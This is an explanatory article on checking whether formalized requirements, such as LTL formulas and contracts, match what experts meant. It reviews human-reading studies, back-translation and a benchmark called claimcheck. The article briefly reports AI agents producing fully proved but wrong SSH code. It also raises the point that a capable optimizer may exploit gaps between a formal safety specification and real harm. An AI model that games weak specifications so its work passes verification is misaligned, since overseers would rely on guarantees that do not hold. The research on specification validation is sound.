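# Checking that formalized requirements match what experts meant

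## What does it mean for a formula to match what an expert meant?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or control system behaves as it should. A proof needs an exact statement to prove, but the people who know how a system should behave (process engineers, cryptographers, railway signallers) seldom write exact statements. They write requirements, which state in ordinary language what the system must or must not do. A person or, often these days, a language model then translates each requirement into logic. This step and the formula it produces are both called formalization. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs, can run only after this step.

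No part of the proof covers the earlier step. If the formula misstates the requirement, the verifier will prove the misstatement just as readily.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the system satisfies the formula, from validation, which checks whether the formula was the right one. *SWE-055*, the page on requirements validation in NASA's software handbook, describes validation as checking that the right system is being produced and verification as checking that it is being produced correctly. Researchers in formal methods have mostly worked on verification. In *Validation Obligations*, Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021) point to the informal judgement that validation always involves as one reason. Someone specifying a new system has no existing reality to compare the model with, only the wishes of the people who will own and use the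 system.

A formula can be proved and still differ greatly from what the expert meant. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI coding agents write a library of security software, and prove things about it, in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. All 49,280 proof obligations were proved, but the library's version of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, was broken. The SSH standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet exchanged with an independent SSH program came out wrong. The proofs were correct, but for this module they established only that the code was free of overflows, out-of-bounds access and similar run-time errors, which a program can be even if it derives the wrong keys. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) makes the general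 point that once independent checks cover the code, the proofs and the solvers, trust in the result depends on the specifications, which AI agents also write.

### Traces, formulas and contracts

Take a requirement for a pressure vessel: "When the pressure exceeds the limit, the valve shall open." Let p stand for "the pressure exceeds the limit" and v for "the valve is open". At any moment each of these is true or false, so a run of the plant, sampled step by step, yields a sequence of states. Logicians call such a sequence a trace. Write {p} for a state in which only p is true, {p,v} for one in which both are, and {} for one in which neither is. In the trace

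{} {p} {p,v} {v} {} {} …

the pressure exceeds the limit at the second step, the valve is open at the third, the pressure is back to normal at the fourth and the valve has shut by the fifth.

On this view, a property is just a set of traces, and a formula is a finite way of picking out such a set. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), a paper on logics of this family, sets up its definitions this way. The best-known member of the family is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (→). Four of these time operators are enough here, and the explanations below expand slightly on those in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022).

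| Formula | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|
| G x ("always") | x holds at that step and at every later one |
| F x ("eventually") | x holds at that step or at some later one |
| X x ("next") | x holds at the step immediately after |
| x U y ("until") | y holds at that step or some later one, and x holds at every step before y does |

By convention, a trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step, so a formula with no G in front may constrain only that step. Also, p → v counts as true whenever p is false, so it doesn't constrain the valve when the pressure is normal.

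Many programs take an input and return an output, and for these a contract is the more natural form. Its precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and its postcondition is what must be true afterwards. Computer scientists write this as a Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, which means that if P holds when program S starts, Q holds when S finishes. A behaviour is then an input-output pair instead of a trace, and the contract picks out a set of these pairs. Everything below applies to both forms, but a more demanding precondition makes a contract *less* demanding overall, because the program has to satisfy the postcondition on fewer inputs.

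### Too weak and too strong

The expert's intent is also a set, I, of the behaviours the expert would accept, whether or not the requirement's wording states it fully. A formula φ allows a set of behaviours ⟦φ⟧, and it matches the intent when ⟦φ⟧ = I. A formula that doesn't match allows behaviours the expert would reject, excludes behaviours the expert would accept, or both.

- It is too weak when ⟦φ⟧ ⊄ I, that is, when it allows at least one behaviour the expert would reject.
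- It is too strong when I ⊄ ⟦φ⟧, that is, when it forbids at least one behaviour the expert would accept.

Either fault makes the formula a misformalization. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define the same inclusions but call a formula "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strong. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses the two words the other way round, an ambiguity that "weak" and "strong" avoid.

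Lahiri's paper also gives a good example of a weak contract, which GPT-4 wrote for a program that should find the elements two arrays have in common. The postcondition required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and no element to occur twice. Human reviewers labelled this contract "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. Replacing an "if" with "if and only if" fixes this.

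A formula can also be too weak and too strong at once. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one person wants to keep one copy of each number and expects [1,2,3,4], while another wants to remove every number that repeats and expects [1,3,4]. A contract written for the first reading allows an answer that the second person would reject and forbids the only one they would accept.

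When a formula is too strong, good designs fail verification, and an engineer eventually investigates why. A formula that is too weak is harder to notice because it makes proofs easier, so nobody has a reason to investigate. It is also more dangerous, because a system can be proved to satisfy it and still do harm. If a formula is only too strong, ⟦φ⟧ lies inside I, so any system that satisfies it behaves acceptably, though the system may be more constrained than necessary.

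### Four readings of the valve requirement

Here are four formulas that somebody might write for the valve.

| Candidate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | G(p → v) | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open at that same step. |
| B | G(p → F v) | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open then or at some later step. |
| C | G(p → X v) | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open at the next step. |
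| D | p → F v | If the pressure is high at the very first step, the valve is open then or at some later step. |

A implies B because F includes the present step, so if the valve is open at every step with high pressure, it is open "then or later" at each of those steps. C also implies B, since the next step is one of the later ones. B implies D because B requires at every step what D requires only at the first. Thus ⟦A⟧ and ⟦C⟧ both lie inside ⟦B⟧, which lies inside ⟦D⟧. Neither A nor C implies the other.

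A distinguishing example is a trace that one candidate allows and another forbids. Four such traces are enough to tell all the candidates apart. In each one, nothing happens after the steps shown.

| Trace | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. {p,v} {} {} … | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| 2. {p} {v} {} … | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| 3. {p} {} {v} {} … | forbids | allows | forbids | allows |
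| 4. {} {p} {} … | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |

Which candidate is right depends on what the expert means. If the expert means B and does not mind a delay, A and C are too strong and D is too weak. If the expert means C, because the valve needs one control cycle to move and must be open after that cycle, B and D are too weak. A is then too weak because it allows trace 1, and too strong because it forbids trace 2.

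Real people hold readings A, B and C. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 people who work with requirements, most of them in Germany, to interpret twelve conditional sentences, and offered them these three timings. For one sentence with "when", 43 chose the next step, 34 the same moment and 19 some indefinite later point. Hardly anyone would mean D, that the valve need respond only to pressure that is high at start-up, but people can write it by leaving out a single G. That was the most common error when Greenman and colleagues had students and researchers translate English into LTL.

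Fischbach and colleagues also found disagreement over whether a condition such as "when the pressure exceeds the limit" means "only when", which none of the four candidates captures. Across all sentences, 51% of answers treated the condition as only sufficient for what follows, and 46.9% treated it as necessary too. On the second reading, the valve must stay shut while the pressure is normal. A valve that is always open satisfies A, B, C and D, so all four are too weak for an expert who would reject such a valve.

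Even choosing the symbols involves some interpretation. "Shall open" might describe a movement from shut to open, while v describes a position. The meaning of X also depends on how long a step lasts, which could be a millisecond or a minute.

### Why no algorithm can decide the match

Software can decide whether two LTL formulas allow the same traces because both formulas are written descriptions that a program can work on. It can't compare ⟦φ⟧ with I in the same way, because I has no written description and only the expert knows it. Dai and colleagues conclude that no automatic check of the match is possible, and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) calls the user's role in it "not a design choice but rather a property of the problem". If the expert wrote I down in logic, the result would be another formalization, which might also fail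 to match what the expert meant.

The expert can judge single behaviours. One judgement may be enough to show that a formula is wrong. If the formula allows a trace that the expert rejects, it is too weak, and further evidence cannot change that. Showing that a formula is right is much harder because there are so many possible traces. With two propositions, there are four possible states at each step, so the first ten steps can go in more than a million different ways.

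Checking takes much less work if we can assume that the expert meant one of a few known candidates. For the valve, two questions would be enough. The expert would first judge trace 3, which separates A and C from B and D, and then trace 1 or trace 4, to separate the remaining pair. But if the assumption is false, the procedure can choose the wrong formula. An expert who meant "when and only when", at the same moment, would reject trace 3 and accept trace 1, so the procedure would choose A, which allows the valve that never shuts.

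A language model may guess well what the expert means, based on how engineers usually write about valves, but only the expert can confirm whether the guess is right.

There may also be behaviours the expert has never judged. Someone who has run such plants for twenty years may never have considered what should happen if the pressure crosses the limit for a millisecond and falls back before the valve could move. Mashkoor and colleagues note that requirements are incomplete at the start of a project and change during it, as people learn how the system will affect their surroundings. When they built and validated a formal model of a European train control standard, they found around 40 issues in the requirements document itself. It is therefore more realistic to divide behaviours into three groups: those the expert accepts, those they reject, and those they have not decided on. A formula is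 still too weak if it allows a behaviour the expert rejects and too strong if it forbids one they accept. It is neither right nor wrong about an undecided behaviour until the expert decides, and an example that makes them decide is useful even if it exposes no error.

### What rests on it in AI safety

The problem is serious for one proposal in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It would be built from a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the specification were too weak, the proof would still be valid but would not guarantee safety. They admit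 that a word like "harm" is very hard to formalize, and that a stand-in which tracks harm in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. Unlike a valve, a capable optimizer may in effect search for the gap between the two. Dalrymple also launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). By May 2026, as AI advanced faster than the programme had projected, it had shifted its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In that month's *Safeguarded AI* thesis, its present director, Ammann, expects that as proof search scales up "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme's aims, she writes, include better ways for people to audit specifications and to elicit them from experts whose knowledge is tacit,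 partial or divided among several people.

### The families of checks

Nobody can compute whether a formula matches what an expert meant, so people gather evidence instead. The expert can read the formula, but even trained people misread LTL. Back-translation puts the formula into plain language so that the expert can compare it with the original requirement. The expert can also accept or reject examples of behaviour that distinguish the formula from similar ones. These examples often come from mutants, which are copies of the formula with one small deliberate change, such as a deleted G. Other checks don't need an expert because they look for faults that are faults whatever anyone meant. A formula may be vacuous, meaning that it is satisfied only because the situation it describes never arises, or that part of it has no effect. A set of requirements may be inconsistent, so that no behaviour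 satisfies all of them, or unrealizable, so that no system can guarantee them for every behaviour of its environment. If test cases or a trusted program already show correct behaviour, one can test whether the formula allows it and forbids corrupted versions of it. Two people, or two language models, can also formalize the same requirement separately so that their results can be compared, though this won't reveal mistakes they both make.

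## Can people tell by reading the formula?

The most direct check is to show the formula to someone who knows the requirement and ask whether it is right. Many papers on temporal logic assume that this works. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that described temporal logic formulas as interpretable by people. None reported asking anyone besides its authors to interpret one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) still lists as a central challenge how people without training in formal methods could tell whether a formula written by a language model has the intended meaning.

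### Two experiments with a robot game

Siu and colleagues ran the missing experiment themselves, using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that is common in robotics. STL formulas compare measured quantities with thresholds, and their operators have time limits. For example, G(pressure > 8 → F[0,2] opening > 0.9) requires that whenever the pressure is above 8 bar, the valve is more than 90% open at some point in the next two seconds.

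Each participant saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with STL rules for how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants chose one of three answers: the rules were valid, meaning that blue would win with any plan that obeyed them; blue could obey the rules and still lose; or no plan could obey them.

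Here the winning plans represent the intent. Rules that let blue lose are too weak, and rules that no plan can obey are too strong. The experiment counted rules that excluded only some winning plans as valid, so it did not test whether people notice this milder fault.

The 62 participants each judged 30 cases and got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

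The format of the rules made little difference to accuracy. Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and some in English, with one condition per line and indentation to show the nesting. They liked the English best but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, though even the longest had only 49 symbols.

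Experts scored only a little higher than novices, and the correlation between familiarity with formal methods and score was weak (0.28). Thirteen participants counted as familiar, based on their own ratings, which Siu and colleagues lowered when participants' explanations did not support them. These thirteen were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An expert reader's confidence may therefore not help much in deciding whether to believe their answer.

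Participants also tended to approve the rules. They were right more often than not when the rules were valid and wrong more often than not when the rules allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one way to win within the rules and stopped when they found it. But rules that allow a win can still be too weak, and showing that they are requires finding a plan that obeys them and loses. This bias is unfortunate because a verifier won't flag rules that are too weak either.

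If people stop looking too early, making them look for longer might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 people and a similar game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each person judged ten sets of rules, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so chance was 50%. A control group simply answered. The other participants had to draw three trajectories that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, software rejected any trajectory that broke the rules.

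| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. These figures exclude four people who took part in a think-aloud version and eight who had evidently given up. Most of the 20-point increase over the earlier experiment's 45% comes from the change in the number of answer choices. Participants beat random guessing by 15 points in this experiment and by 12 points in the earlier one.

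Drawing examples may still help despite this result. With 13 to 15 people left in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Hurley and colleagues also point out that participants had only one session, while the teaching studies that inspired the method often ran for a semester.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories that participants drew broke the rules they were supposed to obey. Some people had made small timing errors, some had ignored part of the rules and some had drawn nonsense to get past the question. But when the rules were invalid, participants in this group who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed the rules than those who answered correctly. Rules that are too weak can still allow many winning trajectories, so a careful person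 could draw three of them and answer "valid". Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a losing trajectory that the rules forbade, so they were right by accident.

One participant had a better method: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and asking whether the rules would stop it from getting caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases like this, or having software find and show them. They did not see the approval bias again, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules.

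### What people misunderstand in LTL

Neither experiment shows which parts of a formula people get wrong. Greenman and colleagues investigated this for LTL in four rounds of surveys. In the first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, and their wrong answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions. The later rounds tested for these in 57 students from the following year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described three coloured lights or, in the last round, the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive.

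Participants had to decide whether a given trace satisfied a formula, translate a formula into English and translate English into a formula. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to five more groups. Three of these groups also answered questions on a version of LTL for finite traces. One of the three consisted of people attending a research symposium on that logic and some of their colleagues.

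| Group | Wrong on traces | Wrong on formula to English | Wrong on English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students, finite traces | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students, finite traces | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium researchers, finite traces | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 US students, before any lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
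| 24 US students, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The top three rows come from the original surveys. Their trace percentages are calculated from counts of identified misconceptions, so they may be slightly low. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so it is safer to compare figures along a row than down a column. For instance, the symposium researchers may have made more mistakes than the UK students because they had only 15 minutes at the conference, while the students did the survey as homework shortly after a lecture.

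The two studies produced a catalogue of misconceptions. The table below gives the main ones, where r, g and b mean that the red, green or blue light is on.

| Misconception | Formula | What people take it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming an "always" | r → X X X r | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later. | If red is on at the first step, it is on at the fourth. |
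| Assuming an "eventually" | r | Red is on at some point. | Red is on at the first step. |
| Weak "until" | r U g | Red stays on until green comes on, which may never happen. | Green must come on. |
| Exclusive "until" | r U g | Red goes off when green comes on. | Red may stay on. |
| Wrong step | G(r → g) | Whenever red is on, green is on at the next step. | Whenever red is on, green is on at the same step. |
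| Extra operator | G g U G ¬g | Green is on for a while, then off for good. | Green is never on. |
| Unconstrained beginning | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | Red is on exactly once. | Red may go on and off many times before it goes off for good. |
| Spreading "next" | G ¬X X X r | Red is never on for three steps in a row. | Red is off from the fourth step onwards. |
| Repeating cycle | G(b ∧ X ¬b) | Blue alternates between on and off. | Nothing, because no trace satisfies it. |

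Only the students who were new to LTL thought that "next" spreads over several steps, but experienced people made some of the other errors too. Eight answers from the symposium group had the unconstrained beginning. About half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who thought aloud, and two of the 29 researchers made the weak "until" error. Finite traces cause further errors. Seven answers explained G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) but did not mention that it forbids red on a finite trace, since each red light would require another one two steps later.

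The same errors appear in more recent data from an online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). The tutor uses the catalogue to alter a correct formula and offers the results as wrong options. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. Assuming an unstated "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. Another 24% came from expecting a formula to be stronger than it is in some other way, as with the unconstrained beginning. A person who makes either mistake when writing will usually produce a formula that is too weak.

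### Why writing is harder than reading

Every group in the table did worst when translating English into LTL. One reason is that English leaves out much of what LTL needs. For example, participants had to translate "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row." The sentence doesn't contain the word "always", so the writer has to notice that the formula needs a G. Translating LTL into English is easier because the formula shows every operator, and it is often enough to replace each one with its English name. "Red is on until green is on" is an acceptable translation of r U g even if the translator doesn't know whether green must ever come on.

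Some of the gap may also come from the marking, because Greenman and colleagues counted a formula as correct only if it was equivalent to the one they expected, while an English answer could be vague and still pass. The English questions were sometimes ambiguous too. The researchers judged that 18 of the formulas from the 57 students were correct for a reasonable reading other than the intended one. For example, "Blue will turn on" can imply that blue is off at first. The students' software also used the word "after" for X, which led some students to put "after" between two conditions, as in English.

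People make fewer errors when reading formulas than when writing them, but some of the mistakes are the same. They tend to leave out operators such as G when writing, and to supply missing ones when reading. Eight of the 57 students, four of the 29 researchers and four of the 11 students who thought aloud read an "always" into r → X X X r. (Each researcher saw only a random selection of the questions, so the rate among those who saw this one was higher.) Candidate D for the valve, p → F v, has the same form. Someone who wrote D but meant B, G(p → F v), could reread it and think it was right, and a colleague with the same habit would agree.

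People were most accurate when deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula, but even here they seem to be biased towards approval. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers from the earlier surveys and found that participants had more trouble recognizing that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

### Formulas that look like English

A different approach is to have experts read something closer to English. In the pattern language HanforPL, engineers write requirements by filling in fixed sentence templates, each with an exact meaning in logic. One template requires that, at all times, "if R holds, then S holds after at most T time units". In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people understand the templates as the logic defines them. They recruited 37 people, mostly computer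 scientists and requirements engineers, partly through contacts at a car manufacturer, and later removed one who had misunderstood the task. Participants looked at 17 templates with four timing diagrams each and decided whether each diagram fulfilled the requirement.

The 26 people with no training in the language got 75% of the 68 questions right, where guessing would give 50%. The ten with some training got 79%, which was not significantly better. Almost everyone understood the simplest templates, such as "it is always the case that R holds" (99%). A few phrases did badly:

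| Phrase | Its meaning in the logic | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R must change from false to true, so being true from the start does not count. | 11–17% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | S must hold immediately afterwards. | 42–53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may begin at the same moment as R. | 47% |
| "R holds after at most T seconds" | R must hold permanently from then on. | 53% |
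| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R. | 64% |

The percentages are for questions that depended on the meaning given in the middle column. Scores near 50% suggest that people were divided or guessing. But the 11–17% for "once R becomes satisfied" means that most readers gave the same wrong answer. They seem to have assumed that R was false just before the diagram began. A review by several people would not catch this kind of error, because most of them would make it.

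Two of the other phrases matter for the valve. About half of the participants thought one of them required S to come later than R, so they would presumably reject a trace in which the valve opens at the same step as the pressure rises. For the other, "if R holds, then S holds as well", 36% thought it forbids S without R, which is the "only when" reading that Fischbach and colleagues also found. While preparing the study, the language's designers discovered that they had mistakenly used "holds after at most" to mean "permanently" in one template and "for some time" in another.

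Henkel and colleagues conclude that the language is understandable, because they deliberately filled the survey with difficult cases and people did well on the templates that industry uses most. Their argument is fair for the average requirement but less reassuring for validation, where the unusual cases are the ones that need checking. They also warn that people may do worse on real requirements, which have complicated expressions in place of R and S.

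English templates did well in the HanforPL study, while English made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag experiment, but the tasks differed. HanforPL participants compared a sentence with a diagram in front of them, whereas players of the game had to consider every plan the rules allowed, which is no easier when the rules are in English. Most of the HanforPL participants also had some training in logic.

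Templates seem to help writers too. In a controlled experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants formalized compliance rules, and their formalizations were more often correct overall in a pattern language than in LTL.

### Would an expert do better with their own requirement?

None of these studies asked experts to check formalizations of their own requirements. The participants were mostly students, members of the public and researchers, and they were judging games, coloured lights and abstract symbols. A process engineer reading a formula about her own pressure vessel might do much better, because she knows what can go wrong with it and has far more to lose from a mistake than a participant paid a couple of dollars for each correct answer. Hurley and colleagues say that people familiar with the task domain would have been more useful participants. Siu and colleagues decline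 to apply their percentages directly to real-world validation.

The objection is reasonable, but there are reasons to doubt that domain knowledge would solve the problem. In both games the intent was simple, and the experimenters had explained it fully. Participants failed because they couldn't work out what the rules allowed, not because they were unsure what counted as winning. Someone can know a lot about pressure vessels without knowing how U works. The HanforPL results also point this way. Experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the number of correct answers (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering correlated only weakly, and not significantly (0.23). The best and the worst participants both rated themselves as highly experienced in requirements engineering.

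Familiarity with the subject may even do some harm. Siu and colleagues review experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification mentioned things from the real world, participants fell back on everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. An engineer who knows that a relief valve must respond every time the pressure rises might be especially likely to read the missing "always" into candidate D.

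Domain knowledge should help more with finding behaviours to test. An engineer who remembers a valve that opened and then stuck can ask whether the formula allows that. Most participants in the games seem to have skipped this kind of search. The engineer would still have to work out the answer from the formula, unless software did it for her.

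## Does translating the formula back into plain language reveal the error?

Back-translation gives an engineer who can't reliably read LTL an English version of the formula to compare with her own requirement. It should be easier than formalization because the formula already contains every detail that the English needs. How much she learns depends on how many of those details the translation keeps and whether she notices the ones that differ from her requirement.

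### Translating by fixed rules

A program can back-translate a formula by replacing each operator with a fixed phrase. *Formal Specifications from Natural Language* (2022) describes a grammar of English with the same structure as the grammar of LTL, so that each part of a formula becomes a part of a sentence. *DeepSTL* (2021) pairs each STL formula with a set of possible English sentences. Both projects used their rules to make training data for programs that translate English into formulas, but such rules can also be used to check formulas.

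It helps here if the rules track which step each part of the formula refers to. The following rules are one way to do this. E(x, t) is the English version of x at step t, and translation begins with t as the first step.

| Formula | English version at step t |
|---|---|
| p | the pressure is above the limit at t |
| x → y | if E(x, t), then E(y, t) |
| G x | at every step s from t onwards, E(x, s) |
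| F x | at t or some later step s, E(x, s) |
| X x | at the step s right after t, E(x, s) |

Candidate D for the valve was p → F v. The rule for "→" gives "if E(p, first step), then E(F v, first step)", and the rules for p and F complete the sentence: "If the pressure is above the limit at the first step, then the valve is open at the first step or some later one." An engineer who reads this can see that D applies only to the pressure at the first step. The translation of candidate B, G(p → F v), begins "At every step", so the wording shows that D lacks the G.

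The rule for p exposes the error because it adds "at the first step", which has no symbol in D. Simpler rules could turn p into "the pressure is above the limit" and F into "eventually". D would then become "If the pressure is above the limit, the valve is eventually open", and most people would take this to apply at all times. Greenman and colleagues found that people already misread formulas this way.

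Fixed rules translate a formula into English correctly unless they contain a bug, so someone can check them once and then rely on them. But the English they produce is stiff. Negation is awkward, for example, because English verbs change form when negated. One grammar in *Formal Specifications from Natural Language* therefore allows "not" only directly before a basic proposition, so a formula like ¬G v ("not always open") would first have to be rewritten as F ¬v ("at some point not open").

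A bigger problem arises when the formal model and the requirement describe different things. In *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, Guta and Kusper (2025) had a language model turn the requirements for a web shop into UML diagrams, a standard notation for software designs. Fixed rules then turned the diagrams back into English for the person who wrote the requirements to check. One requirement was "Validate stock on each cart update". Its English version listed the shopping cart's data fields, operations and links to other objects, and was identical to the version for a requirement about recalculating totals. It mentioned an operation called validateStock but not when it runs, so the person checking it could not have verified the words "on each cart update". Guta and Kusper conclude that mechanical translation is not enough, even when the text reads well.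 LTL formulas are usually closer to the requirement than a class diagram is, so this problem should be less severe for them.

### Paraphrasing with a language model

Language models write more natural English, but they may omit details that distinguish one formula from another. "When the pressure is high, the valve opens" is a reasonable summary of A, B and C, although the three allow different behaviour. This paraphrase is also nearly identical to the original requirement and ambiguous in the same way, so an engineer who compared it with the requirement would approve whichever formula she had been given.

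A more exact paraphrase of C would include "at the next step". These words are not in the requirement, and only the engineer knows whether she meant them. A second model asked to compare the texts could therefore reasonably flag them as an addition or accept them as a harmless clarification.

A model that has just read the requirement may also explain the intended formula instead of the one it wrote. If the intended formula was B and the model left out the G, its explanation could still contain the word "whenever". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* describes an experiment in which six models each formalized 15 requirements five times. With each formula, they also wrote a short explanation linking phrases of the requirement to operators, so that people without training could check the result. The experiment measured how accurate and consistent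 the formulas were, but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find an error.

### Hiding the requirement from the translator

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) deals with this danger by splitting the work between two models. The translator gets the formal statement and any definitions needed to understand it, but not the requirement, and describes in English what the statement guarantees. A separate judge then compares that description with the requirement, without access to the formal statement, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

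One of their examples is a program that should remove the first element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which is the array without its *last* element. The translator described it that way, and the judge pointed out that the requirement was to remove the first element. The contract does drop one element from an end of the array, so a model biased toward accepting it might have missed the wrong index.

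The test set for this method contains 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. In 362 pairs, the formal statement is a contract in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. These contracts are based on 62 textbook programs. The rest are mathematical competition problems formalized in the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). In 1,380 pairs the formal statement doesn't match the requirement, usually because it was deliberately altered, for instance by negating it, changing a number or replacing "for all" with "there exists". All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass verification.

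If every edited statement in a benchmark built from mutants is wrong and every untouched one is right, a judge can score well by noticing edits, without understanding the statements. Amster and colleagues therefore included 1,029 equivalent mutants, which are statements edited without changing their meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation. The correct answer for these is that they match. Software proved each edited statement equivalent to its original for Dafny and Lean, while the edits for Isabelle and Rocq follow laws of logic that hold for any statement.

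The score is macro recall, which averages the share of wrong formalizations that the judge disputes and the share of right ones that it accepts. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. One baseline gave the judge model the requirement and the formal statement together in a single call. A stronger baseline added the list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch that claimcheck gives its own judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

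| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also gets the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The 95% margins are about two points for the proof assistants and three to four for Dafny. claimcheck beats the single call by 8.2 to 9.8 points, and it beats the single call with the list by 4.2 to 6.0 points.

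However, most of this gain comes from raising fewer false alarms rather than finding more errors. The single call with the list wrongly disputed 14% to 34% of the correct formalizations, depending on the language, while claimcheck disputed 8% to 22%. Compared with the single call, claimcheck's recall on wrong formalizations was slightly higher for Dafny (94.5% against 92.3%), up to 3.3 points lower for Isabelle and Rocq, and 7.5 points lower for Lean (88.4% against 95.9%). A plain English description probably leaves out harmless oddities that would otherwise cause false alarms, but also some small, real differences. This would fit the result for Lean, where many of the faults are small, such as a changed number or "less than" in place of "at most".

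Further tests changed one part of the method at a time. When the translator also received the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and recall on wrong formalizations fell by 6.0 to 8.8. This is good evidence that a translator who knows what the formula should mean tends to describe that meaning instead of the formula's actual one. Giving the judge the formal statement as well as the description lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mostly through extra false alarms. Removing the description from that version lowered them by another 2.8 to 6.0. Amster and colleagues also tested whether the list revealed the answers by deleting some of the harmless rewrites that the benchmark uses, and the scores changed by less than a point.

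The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, claimcheck gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over the single call, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro it gained 6.2 to 27.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call. With the list, its single call came within a point of claimcheck in every language, so back-translation had little benefit for the strongest judge. These comparisons used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also gets the formal statement, and the better version might still help Gemini a little. But Gemini's single call also beat the best version of claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of the four languages, so someone with a strong model may not need back-translation.

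The benchmark is also fairly easy. In Isabelle, 92% of the wrong statements just negate the right one, and in Rocq 83% do. All the statements are short, and the errors were planted deliberately. Real mistakes may be harder to spot in translation. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, which used model-written Lean statements labelled by hand. In that comparison, back-translation did worse than a judge given both the original and the formal statement, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65 against 0.85.

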